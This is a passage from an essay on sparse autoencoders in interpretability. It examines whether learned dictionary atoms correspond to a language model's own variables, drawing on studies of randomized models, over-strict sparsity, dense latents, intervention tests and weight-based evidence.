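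They then trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of a dictionary instead of activation vectors. This "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 atoms using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The parts of an atom for Albert Einstein included atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The basic atoms also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

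So the units depend on how many atoms the analyst allows, and fitting many activations doesn't remove the choice in the first premise. But the experiment doesn't show that scientists and Germany are the network's own units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and it is another sparse autoencoder, so the sceptical argument applies to its codes too. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique and complete set of basic units exists, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

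### Features of the activations and features of the model

A sparse description can fail to reconstruct a vector accurately, even though an exact minimum-l2 code always exists, so sparsity is less a matter of taste than the second premise suggests. A dictionary that accurately reconstructs new activation vectors with 50 atoms each therefore captures a regularity that random vectors lack.

That regularity may come from the text rather than the network. Some interpretability researchers therefore distinguish features of the activations, which help describe how the activation vectors are distributed, from features of the model, which are the variables the model uses in its own computations. One way to make this precise is to define features of the activations as those that give the shortest description of the vectors, and features of the model as those that give the simplest graph of how earlier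 variables produce later ones.

For example, suppose a network receives two numbers that lie on a complicated curve in all its data. The network might treat the numbers as independent and never use the curve. An autoencoder would still do well by learning atoms for small segments of the curve. Its description would be accurate on new data from the same source, but it would describe the data rather than the network's computation.

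A network can also create structure that it doesn't use. Suppose that ten neurons approximate the square of a number, and that the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. That sum corresponds to one direction in a ten-dimensional space. The activations also vary in other directions because each neuron responds differently to the input, and an autoencoder's training objective doesn't distinguish the useful direction from the rest.

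A sparse autoencoder can teach us something even when its atoms don't exactly match the variables a network computes. If the network computes color and shape separately but the dictionary has atoms for "red square" and "red circle", we can add up the effects of the red atoms to find the effect of redness. A similar argument applies to individual neurons, which describe the activation vector with no error, but we want a decomposition to save us the work of recombining its parts. Having to do this work matters little if we only want to know whether the model represents redness, but to learn how the model uses redness, we have to find the right combination from the later layers.

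Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much of the apparent structure requires a trained network. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active atoms on activations from the original and randomized models. A Llama model wrote and tested descriptions of 100 atoms from each autoencoder.

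In many settings, especially in larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for randomized models as for trained ones. When the researchers replaced each token's usual vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance. The score therefore depends on consistent information about the text, which even a random network passes along, but it doesn't require learned computation.

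One measure, the range of tokens on which an atom is active, did distinguish the trained models from the randomized ones. In trained models this range was wider in later layers, as we would expect if the atoms there stood for more abstract properties, whereas in randomized models atoms in every layer were active on only one or a few tokens. An atom that detects the word "cat" in a random network may accurately describe what that network does, since the network does little more than pass on the identity of the word. The regularity is still a fact about the activations, but the experiment weakens the inference that easily labeled atoms are variables that the network learned to compute.

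### When the sparser code is the wrong one

Even if a network's features are truly sparse, an analyst could recover the wrong ones by requiring too much sparsity. Suppose that d1 and d2 often occur together, but the autoencoder may use only one atom per vector. For x = (1, 1), using d1 alone leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting this atom 10 degrees toward d2 reduces that error to 0.66 and adds an error of only 0.03 on x = (1, 0). For small angles, the reduction is proportional to the angle and the added error to its square, so some tilt always lowers the total error if the features ever occur together and this atom has to represent both.

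Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrate the problem with 50 known, mutually perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. On average 11 features were active at once, and their occurrences were correlated. An autoencoder with 11 active atoms learned the features exactly, but one limited to five mixed correlated features together. Its average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true features and also limited to five, so choosing the lower error at equal sparsity would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

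They also prove that when the allowed number is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from it will move away. Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite distortion. An atom for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two seldom appear in the same text.

The 50 features are perpendicular, so each vector in this experiment has only one exact code in terms of them. The failure therefore comes from setting the rule in the second premise too strictly, not from the many codes in the first premise. The success at 11 active atoms supports the defenders of sparsity, because the right amount of sparsity found the true variables. But the true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly what the right number is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the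 number at which the atoms overlap least on average. On Gemma 2 2B, this agreed with the number that worked best for detecting concepts, and they conclude that most autoencoders in use have too few active atoms.

Some variables may not be sparse. Most trained dictionaries contain a few "dense" atoms that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and some researchers have treated them as training errors and tried to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from the activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense atoms. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary atoms didn't have this effect, so the dense atoms reflect something in the activations rather than an artifact of training.

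Many dense atoms also track something that a language model would plausibly need all the time. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. In one late layer, a fifth of the dense atoms raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense atoms, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Still, a rule that prefers rarely active atoms would be poorly suited to finding a variable that the network uses on every token.

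In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues roughly estimate how important this dense part is. They used a 24-dimensional linear component to describe part of Gemma 2 2B's activations, then a sparse autoencoder to describe the rest, which reduced the number of dense atoms by up to 84%. Removing the 24-dimensional part from the activations multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5. Removing the 24 directions with the most variance, which are geometrically almost the same, multiplied it by only 2.8, and ablating the 787 sparse dictionary atoms most aligned with the dense part multiplied it by 2.9.

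A large loss doesn't by itself show that the model uses the removed part as a set of variables, because removing so much could push the later layers outside their normal operating range. The comparison with the highest-variance directions makes such disruption less likely to be the whole explanation. Together, the two studies are evidence against assuming that the network follows a sparsity rule everywhere, though sparsity may still work well for the rest of the activation vector.

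### Networks that use several sets of variables

So far, one of the exact codes has matched, and the difficulty has been finding it. But it's possible that no single code matches. For example, a language model might represent a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace whose dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a particular combination of these attributes, so the same vector can be written either as one animal or as a sum of 50 attributes.

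Some later circuits read the animal directions, for example to recall a fact about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal might trigger someone's allergies. The model uses all 1,050 variables, but we can't use all their values as coefficients in one decomposition. The animal terms alone add up to the whole vector, and so do the attribute terms, so including both would give twice the vector.

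The same thing happens in the two-dimensional example if one later neuron reads d1, another reads d2 and a third reads d3. For x = (1, 1), their inputs are the dot products 1, 1 and 1.414. The network uses all three numbers as variables. But using them as coefficients on d1, d2 and d3 gives (2, 2) instead of x, so they are neither an exact code for x nor a sparse one.

Halving every coefficient would make the total right but the explanation worse. In the animal example, the circuit that recalls facts about elephants would then seem to get half its input from the elephant atom and half from 50 attributes. Using only animals gives that circuit a simple explanation but connects every circuit that reads size to a thousand animals. Using only attributes has the reverse problem. A sparsity rule would select the animals, because they need one active atom instead of 50, and would make the circuits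 that read attributes look complicated.

One objection is that the elephant isn't a separate variable in this model, because it is only a sum of attributes and the model can't represent an elephant apart from them. This depends partly on what counts as a variable. The attributes are basic if variables are the parts that can change independently, but the elephant also counts if variables are the quantities that later circuits take as input. In that case, an explanation that leaves out the elephant will have trouble describing how the model recalls facts about elephants. The second definition seems more useful for a mechanistic explanation, which has to include how the network uses its variables.

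This thought experiment doesn't show how often language models work this way. But it relies only on the ordinary assumptions that each variable is a single number and that a circuit can read it along a direction. There is no obvious reason why training would make every circuit in a layer use the same set of directions.

Networks may also not represent everything they use as a direction. There is good evidence that they represent many variables this way, but it doesn't follow that they represent all of them this way. A chess program may prefer one move because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better expected result. The preference is visible in the program's behavior, but the reason for it may not exist as a variable anywhere. Even a variable that is a direction may have no meaning as a property of the text. For example, it may count steps in an internal calculation, and a label based on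 the texts that activate it would probably miss that role.

These cases mean that a list of active atoms could be accurate about the atoms it includes and still leave out part of the mechanism, though they don't show that any particular attribution is wrong. Such omissions would matter most for proposals to make a model safe by cataloging all its features.

### What interventions can show

The third premise is the easiest to challenge with experiments. If changing an activation along an atom changes the output as expected, later layers respond to that direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats such an intervention as necessary for any causal claim about a feature, because activation patterns suggest what a feature represents but not how changing it affects the rest of the model.

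An effect on the output does not by itself show that the network uses an atom, because any direction that overlaps with one the network reads will have some effect. In the original example, where later layers read only d1, adding one unit of d3 raises the output by 0.707. That unit of d3 is made of 0.707 units of d1 and 0.707 units of d2, and only the d1 part changes the output. We therefore also need to know whether the atom works better than other directions would.

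Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted one part to random values. They used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. In the mildest version, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts with a single atom, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for full training.

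It also did as well on causal editing, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. In this test, the researchers encode a word such as "Paris", replace some of its coefficients with those of "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places the city in Japan. The edit should leave other facts unchanged, such as the language people speak there.

However, the mildest restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any useful one, so each atom can still point to a substantial degree toward something useful. Freezing the directions completely reduced the share of variance explained by one design from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for another from about 0.73 to about 0.60, so learned directions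 do matter. But the experiment shows that good scores for interpretability, detection and editing are not enough to establish that an atom points in the right direction, since atoms forced to point well away from it score nearly as high.

Korznikov and colleagues' test with known features leads to a similar conclusion. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average and some much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. The test is hard because, for random dictionaries of this shape, even l1 minimization with the true directions typically stops working at about 16 active directions. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so the data contained enough information to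 recover them. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not of the method itself.

Having the right direction isn't sufficient either. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that recovering a feature's direction and recovering the pattern of when it is active don't generally imply each other. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) demonstrates this in a toy network that stored 22 known features in eight numbers. Bal matched each feature to the closest atom of a sparse autoencoder, then deleted or added that atom and observed how the output changed.

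In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched atoms were never active when their feature was present, so deleting them had no effect. In a poorly trained one, this was true of 17. Some of these atoms matched their feature's direction almost perfectly, partly because the matching score ignored sign. Networks often store two features in opposite directions, and an atom for one then counts as a perfect match for the other, even though it is active only on the first. We can still steer the second feature by subtracting the atom, but we can't use the atom's coefficient to detect that feature, so steering and detection are separate tests.

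Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a published GPT-2 small dictionary. Only seven had a close match, and one of the matching atoms was inactive when its concept was present. Seven is too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models. The toy result is more informative because the true features are known and a perfect geometric match still failed.

The most favorable evidence comes from a task whose mechanism researchers had already studied. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced this prediction to attention heads that detect the repeated name and its position, and to others that copy the remaining name. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the repeated name, its position and the remaining name to build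 a reference dictionary. For example, its direction for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation on prompts where this is true minus the average over all prompts.

They then tried to change one variable at a time by removing one atom from an activation and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model made the same prediction as it did when given the real activation from a prompt with that variable changed. TopK and gated autoencoders trained on this task were competitive with the reference dictionary. ReLU autoencoders with an l1 penalty were clearly worse, and those trained on general text were worse still.

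In Makelov and colleagues' editing test, a control with frozen random atoms also did much worse, whereas the mildly restricted atoms in Korznikov and colleagues' test did not. One likely reason is that the first test allowed only two atoms per edit, so each had to point in a useful direction. The second can swap many atoms at once, and a large group can produce the right change even if no single atom does.

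A dictionary with an atom for every combination of names and positions could represent each prompt with one active atom. Swapping that atom would always give the right answer, but it would change all the variables at once instead of just one. To rule out this kind of success, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

This is evidence against the third premise, because sparse training found directions that work like variables in a mechanism that had been established independently. But the evidence covers only one task with a fixed sentence template, and the best results came from autoencoders trained on that template. The researchers also had to know the mechanism before running the test, which limits the test's use for discovering new mechanisms.

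### From an attribution to an explanation

The best way to separate a good code from an arbitrary one is to predict the result of an experiment that would turn out differently for each. The experiment has to involve something outside the vector, such as the input or the component that writes the feature, because subtracting a given vector from the activation produces the same output whichever code we believe. If (1, 1, 0) is the right code for the original example, removing property A from the input should lower the coefficient of d1 to zero and leave the coefficient of d2 unchanged, which is not how the minimum-l1 code behaves.

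Observational data can't replace such tests. Guo and colleagues prove that the same observed activations and outputs are generally compatible with different effects of an intervention. For example, if A and B always occur together with equal strength, every observed vector is a multiple of (1, 1), so a network that outputs the first coordinate gives the same outputs as one that outputs the second. Removing the d1 part of the activation reduces the first network's output to zero and leaves the second's unchanged, but no one could predict which would happen from the original data alone.

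The difference also matters when researchers choose features. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, sets of atoms chosen with the gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, statistical tests or regression. But we can't determine from a gradient whether the network uses a direction as a variable.

An attribution should also hold for other codes that are about as good. With a fixed dictionary, we can find the range of a feature's possible scores by solving two linear programs, one for its smallest coefficient and one for its largest. The constraints are that the code reconstructs x within the tolerance and has an l1 norm close to the minimum. If the range is wide, the attribution depends on an arbitrary choice of code. Training runs also learn different atoms, so a convincing result should recur across runs, at least for groups of features.

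The acceptable codes can all give similar values for a coefficient and still be wrong if the rule for accepting them is mistaken. For x = (1, 1), suppose that we accept nonnegative exact codes with an l1 norm up to 10% above the minimum. The coefficient of d1 then lies between 0 and 0.24, but its true value in the original example is 1. To include the correct code, we would have to accept norms up to 41% above the minimum.

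The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on that rule. If an atom is a variable in the mechanism, some earlier component should write along its direction and some later component should read it. In the original example, the output weights of one component point along d1, and the later layers' input weights are (1, 0). No component writes along d3. In a real network the comparison is harder, because many components write to the same vector, normalization rescales it and attention determines where information goes. Several components may also produce one variable together, so we shouldn't expect an atom's direction to match any single component's weights perfectly.

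One pair of atoms that Sun and colleagues studied comes close to meeting this standard. It lies largely in directions that contribute almost nothing when the final weights of Gemma 2 2B turn the activation vector into scores for the next token. But the model divides the whole vector by its overall size before computing the scores, so a large component in these directions can shrink the rest of the vector and make the model's prediction less certain.

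This account predicts that removing the component should make the model's predictions more certain, and it did. It also predicts that the effect should mostly disappear if we hold the normalization fixed, and the effect did become much smaller. The account connects a direction to the weights that read it, but it doesn't identify what writes the component. It also doesn't depend on the code being sparse, since these atoms are active on a large share of tokens.
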